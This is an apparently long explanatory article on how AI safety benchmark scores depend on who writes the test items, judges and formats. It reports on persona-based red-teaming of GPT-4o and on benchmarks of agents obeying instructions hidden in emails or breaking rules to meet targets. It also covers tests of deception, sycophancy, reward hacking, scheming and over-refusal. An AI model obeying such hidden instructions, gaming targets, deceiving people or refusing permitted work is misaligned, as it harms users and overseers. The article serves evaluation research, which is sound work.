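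Across seven models, the average was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. However, a human-written test isn't a perfectly neutral standard. Some models did relatively badly on every model-written test, apparently because they had seen the human-written questions in training.

The researchers also estimated the effects of three causes separately. Wrong answers in the answer key accounted for 67% of the combined effect in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to repeat it when taking the test, and gets credit for it. The choice of subject matter accounted for 18% and 11%, and the style of the questions for 15% and 9%.

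To reduce self-bias, Yuan and colleagues had the models share lists of topics, paraphrase one another's questions and correct their answers after seeing the other models' answers. Together, these steps lowered self-bias in mathematics only from 0.121 to 0.100. Pooling questions from several models lowered it to 0.022, and giving more weight to models whose results agreed with the pool lowered it to 0.014.

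Across all experiments, the full method reduced average self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009. The correlation between models' results on the generated tests and on human-written ones rose from 0.655 to 0.833. With simple pooling, self-bias also fell as more models wrote items, from 0.031 with three models to 0.008 with seven.

Pooling questions from several models probably works by diluting the advantage each model has on questions it wrote. If seven models each write a seventh of the questions, each has an advantage on only its own seventh, and its rivals have the same advantage on theirs. A model that wrote none of the questions could still be at a slight disadvantage.

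### One model with many personas

Asking one model to write under many personas is easier than pooling several models. Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried this for automated red-teaming in *Persona Teaming*. GPT-4o rewrote harmful prompts from a public collection while playing a persona, and also served as the target and the judge. The researchers wrote four personas themselves. In other runs, GPT-4o generated personas to suit each prompt, either red-teaming experts or ordinary users.

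Each result below comes from about 2,000 prompts. The variety score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when prompts share fewer words.

| Persona | Attack success rate | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 0.61 |
| Political strategist | 18% | 0.49 |
| Historical revisionist | 28% | 0.51 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 0.60 |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 0.54 |
| Generated experts | 23% | 0.62 |
| Generated users | 15% | 0.67 |

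The choice of persona matters, since the same model looked more than twice as vulnerable to the historical revisionist as to the yoga instructor. But using a single persona made the prompts less varied, probably because many of them repeated that character's concerns. Generated personas made the prompts only slightly more varied than using no persona, even though the run with generated experts used 200 different ones. Shared vocabulary is also a crude measure of variety, because two prompts can use different words to ask for the same thing.

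These results don't justify treating 200 personas as 200 writers. Deng and colleagues say that the personas can be stereotyped and aren't designed to reproduce what real people with those backgrounds would do. They had no human red-teamers for comparison. Xu and colleagues found that each model's outputs still resembled one another when the model was told to vary its style, and a persona is a similar kind of instruction. A useful test would be to have several models write as the same set of personas. If prompts from the same model were more alike than prompts from the same persona, the personas would be a poor substitute for separate writers.

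### Which way self-bias might run in a safety test

Xu and colleagues measured answer quality, which familiarity with an item should improve. The effect of familiarity on a safety score is less obvious, and the arguments that it would raise or lower the score are inferences rather than findings.

A model might look safer on test items it wrote itself. When asked to write harmful requests, it will tend to write ones it recognises as harmful, which are the ones it is most likely to refuse. It may leave out requests whose danger it doesn't detect, much as Gemini avoided texts it couldn't translate. It might also recognise its own style and detect that it is being tested.

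A model might instead look less safe on items it wrote. It could be good at inventing pretexts that work on it, especially if the test keeps only the attacks that succeed. Deng and colleagues' method uses GPT-4o to write prompts and searches for those that succeed against GPT-4o, so the prompts might work less well on other models.

The largest cause of self-bias in Yuan and colleagues' study, a faulty answer key, has no direct equivalent in most sets of harmful prompts. The other causes, subject matter and style, had much smaller effects. The problem could still return if a model scores its own responses, because it could fail to detect the same harm when judging that it failed to detect when answering.

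Slater and colleagues' results allow a rough check for self-bias, because Grok 4.5 audited itself and other models did the scoring. On sycophancy, DeepSeek scored 1.70 points worse when audited by Grok than by GPT-5.6, while Grok scored 1.00 point better, a difference of 2.70 in Grok's favour. On reward hacking, both scored worse when audited by Grok, DeepSeek by 2.17 points and Grok by 3.08, a difference of 0.91 against Grok. Judging by the published margins of error, chance could easily explain the reward hacking difference but probably not the sycophancy one. Even the sycophancy difference may not be self-bias, since GPT-5.6 might be better at testing Grok than at testing DeepSeek.

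Models may also look safer when they help to test themselves. In Fogliato and colleagues' deception test, GPT-5.5 followed the rules in 82% of conversations when Grok 4.3 played the user, and in over 90% when GPT-5.5 played the user itself. Repeating the test without changes gave 82–87%, so the difference is probably real. But the researchers changed the simulated user for only one target model, so GPT-5.5 may just be a gentler user towards every model.

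They did have three models score the same conversations from all three targets, with Grok 4.3 playing the user throughout. The table shows the percentage of conversations that each judge found free of deception.

| Target | GPT-5.5 as judge | Claude Opus 4.7 as judge | Grok 4.3 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 80% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64% | 97% | 99% |
| Grok 4.3 | 50% | 67% | 97% |

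GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each ranked themselves first, while Grok scored every model leniently and put Opus slightly ahead of itself. Both of the other judges ranked Grok last, although it had written all the scenarios and played the user. It is unknown whether writing the scenarios helped or hurt Grok, because no other model wrote a set for comparison. Finding out would require each model to write scenarios from the same description, every model to be tested on all of them, and an outside scorer to judge the results.

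## Whether separately written safety tests agree

Research teams have independently written dozens of safety benchmarks. Running the same models on several of them is the closest existing substitute for asking different people to write the same test. If the models rank in the same order on each benchmark, it matters less who wrote the benchmarks. If the rankings differ, the writers are only one possible cause, because each team also chose its own topics, question format, scorer and purpose.

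### Swapping prompts and scorers

Khan and Hadfield-Menell separated the effect of the scorer from that of the prompts. They chose five benchmarks that all take their harm categories from the usage policies of major AI companies, and split each into a prompt set and a scorer. They then used every scorer to judge the responses to every prompt set. This gave 25 combinations, five of which were the benchmarks as published.

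The study tested 13 open models. Four were standard chat models, such as Gemma-2-9B. Three were "abliterated", meaning edited to remove their tendency to refuse. The other six were popular versions that developers had trained further, some on finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged that answer.

The last two columns of the table give standard deviations in the unsafe rate, in percentage points.

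| Benchmark | What its scorer looks for | Average score on its own prompts | Spread when its scorer judges different prompt sets | Spread when different scorers judge its prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | Any ethical concern | 0.57 | 13.9 | 19.7 |
| HEx-PHI | Degree of help that breaks a policy | 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5 | 9.0 | 14.2 |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 0.20 | 5.6 | 10.8 |
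| StrongREJECT | A specific, convincing answer instead of a refusal | 0.21 | 14.2 | 10.7 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any answer at all | 0.97 | – | – |

ForbiddenQuestions' scorer treats nearly every answer as a failure, which makes the test look by far the most dangerous, with 97% of responses judged unsafe. For responses to the same prompts, JailbreakBench's scorer rated only about 12% unsafe, and the other three scorers rated between 29% and 45% unsafe. Khan and Hadfield-Menell therefore kept the prompts but left the ForbiddenQuestions scorer out of comparisons that depend on telling models apart.

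With the same scorer and different prompt sets, the median standard deviation in unsafe rates was 9.9 percentage points. A model with unsafe rates of 20%, 25%, 30%, 40% and 45% on five prompt sets would have roughly that standard deviation. With the same prompts and different scorers, the median was 15.5 percentage points.

The evidence that scorers matter more than prompts is tentative. Scorers had the larger effect for only eight of the 13 models, and 13 coin tosses would produce eight or more heads 29% of the time. A test that also accounted for the size of the differences gave a p-value of 0.05. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. The gap was widest for the abliterated and subject-specialised models, and narrower for the standard chat models.

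The design may exaggerate the effect of the prompts, because all the scorers judged the same responses, so chance variation between responses affects only the comparison of prompt sets. But the five teams all started from similar company policies, and writers without that common starting point might have produced prompt sets that differed more.

The 0.099 is not an estimate of the writers' effect either, because the two prompt sets also differ in how prompts were selected. HarmEval used an automatic toxicity detector to select highly toxic prompts, while StrongREJECT looked for requests with specific answers that someone could check. If a writer had submitted the same good prompts to both, each might have selected different ones.

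The way teams selected prompts also seems to have affected how much results depended on the scorer. Scorers disagreed most about responses to HarmEval's prompts and least about responses to StrongREJECT's and JailbreakBench's. A hostile but vague prompt tends to get a response that scorers can interpret in several ways. If the prompt asks for a specific piece of dangerous information, scorers can more easily check whether the response contains it.

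The choice of scorer also affects how much the prompts matter. With JailbreakBench's scorer, unsafe rates had a spread of only 5.6 points across prompt sets. The scorer counts a response as unsafe only if it contains specific harmful details, which probably makes it more consistent. But the spread is also small partly because a strict scorer produces low rates, which have less room to vary. Even with a small spread, the models could still rank differently on different prompt sets.

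### Stable extremes and a shifting middle

Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked the models from 1 (least safe) to 13 (safest) under each combination of prompts and scorer. Gemma-2-9B always ranked between 11 and 13, and two of the abliterated models always ranked between 1 and 4, so Gemma ranked as safer than those two under every combination.

The middle of the ranking was much less stable. One model trained on finance moved across nine positions, and another finance model and a medical model each moved across six. These ranges reflect changes in scorer as well as prompts, so they don't show how much changing the writers alone would have affected a model's rank.

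Developers of competing chatbots are more likely to face the hard comparisons in the middle of the ranking than the easy ones at its ends. The sample includes models deliberately made less safe, so every benchmark has an obvious difference to detect. Commercial models that have all had extensive safety training may be closer together in safety, and their order could depend more on which test is used.

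### Agreement by type of harm

Benchmarks that agree overall can still disagree about a particular kind of harm. To check for this, Khan and Hadfield-Menell used a method that the psychologists Campbell and Fiske published in 1959. It compares two kinds of correlation between model rankings, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

A convergent correlation measures how similarly two benchmarks rank models on the same harm. For example, it would be high for fraud if the models that did badly on one benchmark's fraud prompts also did badly on the other's. A discriminant correlation measures how similarly one benchmark ranks models on different harms, such as fraud and malware. If "fraud" means the same thing in every benchmark and is distinct from the other harms, the convergent correlation should be higher than the discriminant one.

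| Harm | Convergent: same harm, different benchmarks | Discriminant: same benchmark, different harms |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
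| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Fraud, adult content, physical harm and economic harm meet the criterion, but by only 0.003 to 0.029. The benchmarks agree well on these harms and on illegal activity and malware, but much less on hate, political campaigning and privacy. For example, the ranking of 13 models on one benchmark's privacy prompts is a poor guide to their ranking on another's.

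The discriminant correlations make the agreement on fraud (0.842) less impressive. Within a single benchmark, a model's rank on one harm largely predicts its rank on the others, perhaps because some models refuse nearly everything and others comply with nearly everything. Two benchmarks could therefore agree about fraud mainly because both measure a general willingness to comply. The abliterated models probably strengthen this pattern, so agreement might be lower among models that refuse at similar rates.

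The low agreement on privacy could reflect differences between writers. Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched categories by their labels, and the same label can cover very different requests. Some of the prompts they describe are about how someone could use surveillance cameras to obtain private information, while others are about how a person might react to having their travel history collected without consent. A model can answer the travel-history prompts helpfully without harming anyone. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar problem in the adult-content prompts that included a request for dating-app tips.

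But scorers probably contribute too. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found those examples by looking for prompts on which the scorers disagreed most. Some scorers penalise any substantial explanation of how a harm works, while others penalise only step-by-step detail. The published benchmarks differ in both prompts and scorer, so low agreement between them could come from either. Comparing privacy rankings from different prompt sets under a single scorer would show how much the prompts contribute, but it would not separate the effect of the writers from the effect of the subjects they chose.

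Khan and Hadfield-Menell describe the analysis by harm as exploratory, but it has a sensible practical implication. Evidence from several benchmarks is more important when a developer says that a model protects privacy than when a developer says that it refuses to help with fraud.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

When a model judges the responses, someone also has to write its instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) measured how much the wording of those instructions matters. Six models answered 400 prompts from HarmBench, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers under 12 versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The instructions varied in whether they asked the judge to assess a response claim by claim or as a whole, and in whether they gave it an expert persona. For each of the four combinations,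 Zhang wrote three versions that differed only in wording.

DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the judge's instructions, a difference of 24.2 percentage points. Rewording the instructions within a single design moved the rate by 20.1 points. Across the six models, the average range was 13.4 points over all 12 versions of the instructions and 10.8 points within a design. But GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points, so sensitivity to the judge's wording varies greatly between models.

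A range over 12 versions will be larger than a standard deviation, so the 24.2 points are not directly comparable with Khan and Hadfield-Menell's standard deviations. Across the 12 versions, Zhang's published rates have a standard deviation of between 8 and 9 points for DeepSeek and about 5 for Kimi K2.5, a less sensitive model. Rewording the judge's instructions therefore changed DeepSeek's rates nearly as much as replacing the whole prompt set typically changed those of the models Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested.

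Most of the variation came from copyright prompts, where the harmful rate changed by 39.6 points. No other category changed by more than 5.4. Copyright prompts make up a quarter of HarmBench's 400, so a team that included fewer of them would have built a benchmark whose results depended less on the scorer's wording.

As in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study, models with similar scores were the most likely to swap ranks. DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under all 12 versions of the instructions, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest or joint lowest. But GLM-5 looked safer than Sonnet under some versions and less safe under others. Zhang had no human judgments to check the verdicts against, so the study shows how much the verdicts vary with the instructions but not which instructions produce the right ones.

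A benchmark's ranking of models can therefore change even when its prompts stay the same. When two teams publish different results for the same models, comparing their scorers on a shared set of responses would be an easy first check.

### The same questions in another format

Question format can have an equally large effect. *Safety Under Scaffolding* compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same items, keeping the writers and topics constant. Measured safety was higher in the open-ended format, by 4.8 points on BBQ, a test of social bias, and by 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the change of scorer may account for part of these differences.

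The same study tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy. The generalizability coefficient, which measures how well the models' standing on a combined score would carry over to other test conditions, was 0.251 (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.879).

That interval is so wide that the combined score could be useless for comparing models or very good at it. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite the study as reporting "near-zero" generalizability across benchmarks, which is a stronger claim than the October 2026 version supports. Gringras says the study does not prove that the true value is zero, and concludes only that a single combined score is too uncertain to use for deciding whether to release a model.

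Even a precisely estimated coefficient of 0.251 would be little evidence about how much results depend on who wrote the items. A model can be truthful and still refuse too many harmless requests, so there is no reason to expect a truthfulness test and an over-refusal test to rank models similarly.

Gringras also found that the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes, compared with only 0.5% for the choice of scaffold, the software that passes a question to the model and may split it into parts. Some of that 15.1% reflects differences in difficulty. On the sycophancy benchmark, for example, models avoided sycophancy in only 33.8% of direct responses. A hard benchmark lowers all the scores, as a writer of hard questions does, but it need not change the models' order.

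### Benchmarks for agents

AI agents, which can use tools such as email and carry out tasks in several steps, have their own safety tests. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 models on four of them. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out a user's harmful request. AgentDojo and InjecAgent hide malicious instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email, and test whether the agent obeys them. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks rules to meet a performance target.

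The table shows five of the models on three of the benchmarks. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is less safe.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

Grok was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Opus had the best result on ODCV-Bench and one of the three worst on AgentDojo.

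To measure agreement across all four benchmarks, Li and colleagues used Kendall's W, which is 1 when every ranking is the same and 0 when the differences between rankings cancel out completely. For the 11 models with complete results, W was 0.10, with a p-value of 0.94. A simple formula converts W into the average correlation between pairs of rankings, where m is the number of benchmarks:

average correlation = (m × W − 1) / (m − 1) = (4 × 0.10 − 1) / 3 = −0.2

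Four unrelated rankings would have an average correlation of 0 and a W of 0.25. The benchmarks therefore agreed slightly less than unrelated rankings usually would, but chance could easily explain the difference.

InjecAgent contributed almost nothing to this comparison, because ten of the 11 models scored 0 and the other scored 0.02. But it doesn't explain the low agreement, because recalculating W from the published scores without it gives about 0.19, still below the 0.33 expected from three unrelated rankings.

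Li and colleagues conclude that the choice of benchmark can lead to contradictory judgments about safety. But the benchmarks can disagree without any of them being wrong, since an agent may refuse a user's harmful request and still obey instructions hidden in an email. The results are a good argument against calling a model safe on the basis of one benchmark. They are weak evidence about how much results depend on who wrote the items, because the benchmarks test such different things.

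AgentDojo has separate sets of tasks for settings such as banking, travel and the messaging service Slack, all with the same purpose. Across the four settings that enough models completed, correlations between the model rankings were between 0.76 and 0.92, so changing the setting made little difference. The tasks also share makers and a design, so the agreement could come from the shared purpose, the shared makers or both.

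### A trade-off that disappeared

Comparisons between benchmarks usually involve few models, so it is easy to find patterns that don't last. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared AgentHarm with R-Judge, which asks a model to read records of agents' actions and decide whether they were unsafe. Among the first seven models, the correlation between safety on AgentHarm and recognising harmless records on R-Judge was −0.64. Models that were better at avoiding harmful tasks seemed more likely to mistake harmless records for unsafe ones.

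With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18 to see how often a small sample would mislead. In a quarter of the groups, the correlation was at least 0.5 in size, positive or negative. The result for all 18 models is also unstable, since leaving out one developer's models could move it to between −0.22 and +0.39, depending on which developer was left out.

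A study with seven models could therefore have found strong conflict or strong agreement between two benchmarks, depending on which models it included. Li and colleagues' results with 11 models and Gringras's with six could also depend on the choice of models.

Scoring rules can also produce surprising rankings. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models but was the worst at recognising harmless records on R-Judge. AgentHarm's main score measures how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so a weak model may look safe because it fails at the task. R-Judge's usual score is also flawed, because a program that called every record unsafe would get 0.690 out of 1, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested.

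Wang and colleagues did not expect the benchmarks to agree, because each targets a different behaviour. Comparing benchmarks with the same target would reveal more about the writers' influence. AgentDojo and InjecAgent suit this comparison because different teams built them to test whether models obey hidden instructions. But neither study had enough data to compare them, because nearly all of Li and colleagues' models scored zero on InjecAgent and only five of Wang and colleagues' models completed AgentDojo.

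A better comparison is between AgentHarm and StrongREJECT, since both measure compliance with harmful requests. Wang and colleagues gave the models 50 StrongREJECT prompts, each disguised in three ways to get past refusals. Across 19 models, the correlation between StrongREJECT and AgentHarm scores was +0.72 after adjustment for the models' general knowledge. The two benchmarks ranked the models fairly similarly, even though StrongREJECT uses requests for information, AgentHarm uses requests for actions, and their scorers differ.

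This is some of the most encouraging evidence that a ranking can hold when different people write the test items. But it comes from a single pair of benchmarks, and the interval for the correlation is wide, from +0.17 to +0.97. Even with a correlation of 0.72, many models with similar scores could change places.

### Two companies test each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models, including o3 and o4-mini. The companies had written their tests separately, for their own purposes, so the exercise was a rare chance to see how models did on a competitor's items.

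The writers' influence was clearest in a test of whether models keep following a developer's instructions when a user tries to talk them out of it. Human red-teamers had found the test conversations by attacking particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI replayed the same messages to Claude. Both Claude models did better than o3. OpenAI says this was to be expected, because the examples targeted its own models, and that Claude may have weaknesses the test did not cover.

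OpenAI tested resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's refusals) with 60 StrongREJECT questions on subjects its own policies prohibit, each with about 20 variations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly below OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the responses, OpenAI's researchers attributed most of the gap to the automatic grader, which often misjudged responses that redirected the user instead of refusing bluntly. The grader made these mistakes with every model, but more often with the two Claude models.

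Some of the remaining failures depend on which company's policy is applied. One prompt was a question about which tactics for promoting racism had been most effective in the past. The Claude models described discriminatory laws and propaganda, which OpenAI counts as a failure. Another company might accept the same answer as history, so a model trained under one company's policy could lose points on a test written under another's.

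Models did not consistently do better on tests written by their own developer. On OpenAI's tests, Claude did better at following a developer's instructions, while OpenAI's reasoning models did better at resisting jailbreaks. On the scheming tests, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best. Each model also did unusually well or badly on particular subsets of the scheming tests. Since models can have different strengths even on items from a single company, disagreement between two companies' tests does not necessarily mean that the writers differ.

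Anthropic's tests also covered subjects that OpenAI had not prioritised, such as whistleblowing and what OpenAI calls "Spirituality & Gratitude". OpenAI said these less conventional scenarios were a useful check on its models. This is good evidence that a second team widens coverage, but it doesn't show how much the extra items would change a ranking.

The two sets of tests agreed on the broad pattern. VentureBeat reported that both companies found reasoning models resistant to jailbreaks and general chat models such as GPT-4.1 more open to misuse. As with the abliterated models, this difference is large enough that many tests could detect it. OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions, partly because each company knew its own models better than the other's and had different access to them.

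The companies came close to a second exercise in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. A summary of that report by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, says the companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement. Each would have had access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, and neither would have kept the other's data. Those terms would have allowed a comparison of test writers, which needs only the models' responses.

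Ehsan (2026), relying on a podcast's summary of the reporting, writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the agreement fell through for unknown reasons. Ehsan suggests that such deals are fragile because a company that releases a model after a competitor's written warning could face greater legal liability. If so, companies may be reluctant to accept outside test writers because those writers might find something new, which is also why they are useful.

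## Estimating the writer's share of a score

*The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Clark, 1973) criticised how psychologists analysed experiments on language. They would show a few dozen words to a few dozen people and find, say, that people read one kind of word faster than another. Their statistics allowed for the chance that other people would have reacted differently, but not for the chance that other words would have given a different result, so they treated a sample of words as if it were every word they wanted to draw conclusions about. *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Forster and Dickinson) simulated such experiments and found that, in extreme cases, tests that ignored either the variation between people or the variation between words gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended.

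Safety evaluators make a similar mistake when their margin of error allows for different items but not for different writers.

### Splitting a result into parts

To estimate the writers' influence, an evaluator can treat each result as a sum. Suppose a response scores 100 if it violates the standard and 0 if it doesn't, so that the average is a violation rate in percent. Then:

result = overall average + system + writer severity + model-by-writer interaction + item + residual

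Each part after the overall average has its own variance (the square of its standard deviation), written here as V.

| Variance | What it measures |
|---|---|
| V(system) | How much systems differ in their average violation rate across all writers |
| V(writer) | How much writers differ in severity |
| V(interaction) | How much a writer's items favour some systems over others |
| V(item) | How much items by the same writer differ in difficulty |
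| V(residual) | Everything else, including one system's unusual reaction to one item and chance differences between runs |

The invented example from the opening section, in which two systems switched order, shows how the sum works. System A violated 10% of the time on writer 1's items and 30% on writer 2's, while system B violated 20% and 15% of the time. The average of the four rates is 18.75%. A's 30% is that average plus 1.25 points because A is slightly less safe overall, 3.75 because writer 2's items are harder, and 6.25 for the interaction between A and writer 2. In the other invented example, where the order stayed the same, the interaction is zero.

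To separate chance from a system's reaction to a particular item, evaluators need to run each item more than once, but a repeat can turn out to be a copy of the first run. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had language models judge each response three times, and 99.8% of the repeat judgments were initially stored copies of the first. This made the judges look perfectly consistent until Anand noticed the problem.

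### How a thousand items can count as 168

If writers differ, two items by the same writer will tend to give more similar results than two items by different writers. The within-writer correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. For one system's violation rate, it is the share of the variance that comes from the writer:

ρ = [V(writer) + V(interaction)] / [V(writer) + V(interaction) + V(item) + V(residual)]

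When each writer contributes m items, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent items by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative. The table shows this number for 1,000 items and an assumed ρ of 0.05. The last column gives the 95% margin of error for a system with a 20% violation rate.

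| Writers | Items per writer | Design effect | Effective items | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 333 | 17.6 | 57 | ±10.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 5.95 | 168 | ±6.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.45 | 690 | ±3.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | ±2.5 |

An evaluator who ignored the writers would report ±2.5 points in every row. Asking the same people for more items has a limited effect, because the effective number of items cannot exceed the number of writers divided by ρ. With ten writers and a ρ of 0.05, the limit is 200, however many items they write.

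Even a correlation of 0.05 is important, because at a 20% violation rate it means that the rates on different writers' items have a standard deviation of about 9 points. The true value could be higher or lower, and the effective sample size depends heavily on it. With ten writers, 1,000 items would count as about 500 independent items if ρ were 0.01, but only 48 if it were 0.2.

### Uneven contributions

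These calculations assume that everyone writes the same number of items. When they don't, the effective number of writers is a better guide than the headcount:

effective number of writers = 1 / Σp²

p is the share of the items that one person wrote, and Σ adds up the squared shares of all the writers. Ten people who each write a tenth of the items count as ten writers. If one of them writes 91% of the items and the other nine write 1% each, they count as about 1.2 writers.

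In Anthropic's 2022 exercise, about 50 of 324 people made 80% of the attacks, so the effective number of writers was at most about 77. That figure assumes equal contributions among the 50 and among the other 274, and any unevenness within either group would lower it. The same calculation gives at most 12 effective writers for the 84 people who wrote OpenBookQA, and at most 10 for the 132 who wrote CommonsenseQA.

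An evaluator can give every writer equal weight by calculating a violation rate for each one and averaging those rates. But someone who wrote three items then counts as much as someone who wrote 300, so noise could dominate the result. Limiting the number of items per writer in advance avoids having to choose between weighting writers equally and weighting items equally.

### Comparing two systems

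The writers' influence on a comparison is different from their influence on a single score. If two systems answer the same items, subtracting one result from the other removes everything the systems have in common, including the writer's severity and the difficulty of the item. With k writers and m items from each, the remaining uncertainty is:

variance of the difference = 2 × V(interaction) / k + 2 × V(residual) / (k × m)

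The interaction term depends on the number of writers but not the number of items, so adding items from the same writers doesn't reduce it. If the interaction has a standard deviation of 5 points, its contribution to the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 25 / 3), or 4.1 points, with three writers and 1.3 points with thirty.

The next table adds the residual, with an assumed standard deviation of 30 points per response. It shows the standard error of the difference between two systems, in percentage points.

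| Total items | 3 writers | 10 writers | 30 writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4.8 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| 3,000 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| No limit | 4.1 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

Three hundred items from thirty writers give a more precise comparison than 3,000 items from three.

This also clarifies a long-running dispute about Clark's argument. In *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (1999), Raaijmakers and colleagues objected to how researchers had applied it. Carefully matching materials across conditions removes much of the bias Clark warned about. Two systems that answer identical items are as closely matched as possible, so an evaluator who only compares systems can ignore severity. But matching does not remove interaction, which the evaluator can ignore only with evidence that it is small.

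Matching helps less in red-teaming. If every red-teamer attacks both systems, differences in their general skill cancel out. But each attack is tailored to one system, so differences in difficulty between individual attacks still add uncertainty to the comparison.

### Error bars that allow for writers

An evaluator can calculate a valid margin of error without knowing any of these variances. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors for tests whose questions come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage. The calculation multiplies the deviations from the average score for every pair of questions in the same group, adds up the products, divides by the square of the total number of questions, and adds the result to the usual squared standard error. If questions in a group tend to be easy or hard together, most of the products are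 positive and the standard error grows.

Miller calculated clustered standard errors for real results from Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the test is only about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which contains the same maths problems in several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. The questions in each group share a passage or a problem, which is a stronger connection than sharing a writer, so these ratios only show how much the adjustment can vary.

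To adjust for writers, an evaluator treats each writer's items as a group. Comparing two systems is simple when every writer has written the same number of items. Suppose five writers contribute 200 items each, and system A's violation rate minus system B's is −9, −6, −6, −1 and +2 points on the five writers' items. The average gap is −4 points. The standard deviation of the five gaps is 4.4, and dividing it by the square root of five gives a standard error of 2.0 points.

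With only five writers, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of the usual 1.96, so it runs from −9.5 to +1.5 and does not establish whether A is safer. Treating the 1,000 items as independent, with the same residual as before, would give an interval from −6.6 to −1.4, which would lead to the conclusion that A is safer.

The five gaps also provide an estimate of the interaction. Their variance is 19.5, of which the residual alone would produce 2 × 900 / 200, or 9. The remaining 10.5 is twice V(interaction), so the interaction's standard deviation is about 2.3 points.

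Clustered standard errors require only two systems and a record of who wrote each item, and free software such as *evalci* (2026) can calculate them. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that standard methods estimate uncertainty poorly on small benchmarks, and recommend these methods only for benchmarks with at least a few hundred items. When items are grouped by writer, there must also be a reasonable number of writers. With only three, the multiplier used to calculate a 95% confidence interval from the standard error rises from 1.96 to 4.30, and the standard error itself is very unreliable.

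### Planning the next test

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, uses the separate variances to plan future tests. Researchers have mostly applied it to exams, to find out how much a student's mark depends on the examiner and the questions. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains the procedure for scores given by language models. A first study estimates each variance, usually by fitting a statistical model in which every part of the sum can vary at random. The second step uses only arithmetic to predict how reliable the scores would be with different numbers of writers, items or runs.

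For example, suppose a pilot study finds the standard deviations used above, 5 points for the interaction and 30 for the residual, and an organiser wants a standard error of at most 2 points for the difference between two systems. The formula gives several ways to achieve this.

| Writers | Items per writer | Total items |
|---|---|---|
| 12 or fewer | Impossible at any number | – |
| 15 | 180 | 2,700 |
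| 20 | 60 | 1,200 |
| 30 | 26 | 780 |

The best choice depends on what it costs to recruit and train another writer compared with paying for more items.

Generalizability theory also provides a reliability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1. For ranking systems, it is:

coefficient = V(system) / [V(system) + V(interaction) / k + V(residual) / (k × m)]

If absolute scores matter, for instance because a system must stay below a fixed violation rate, the calculation must also include V(writer) and V(item). Kishore calls this version the dependability coefficient. It cannot exceed the ranking coefficient, because it includes more sources of error.

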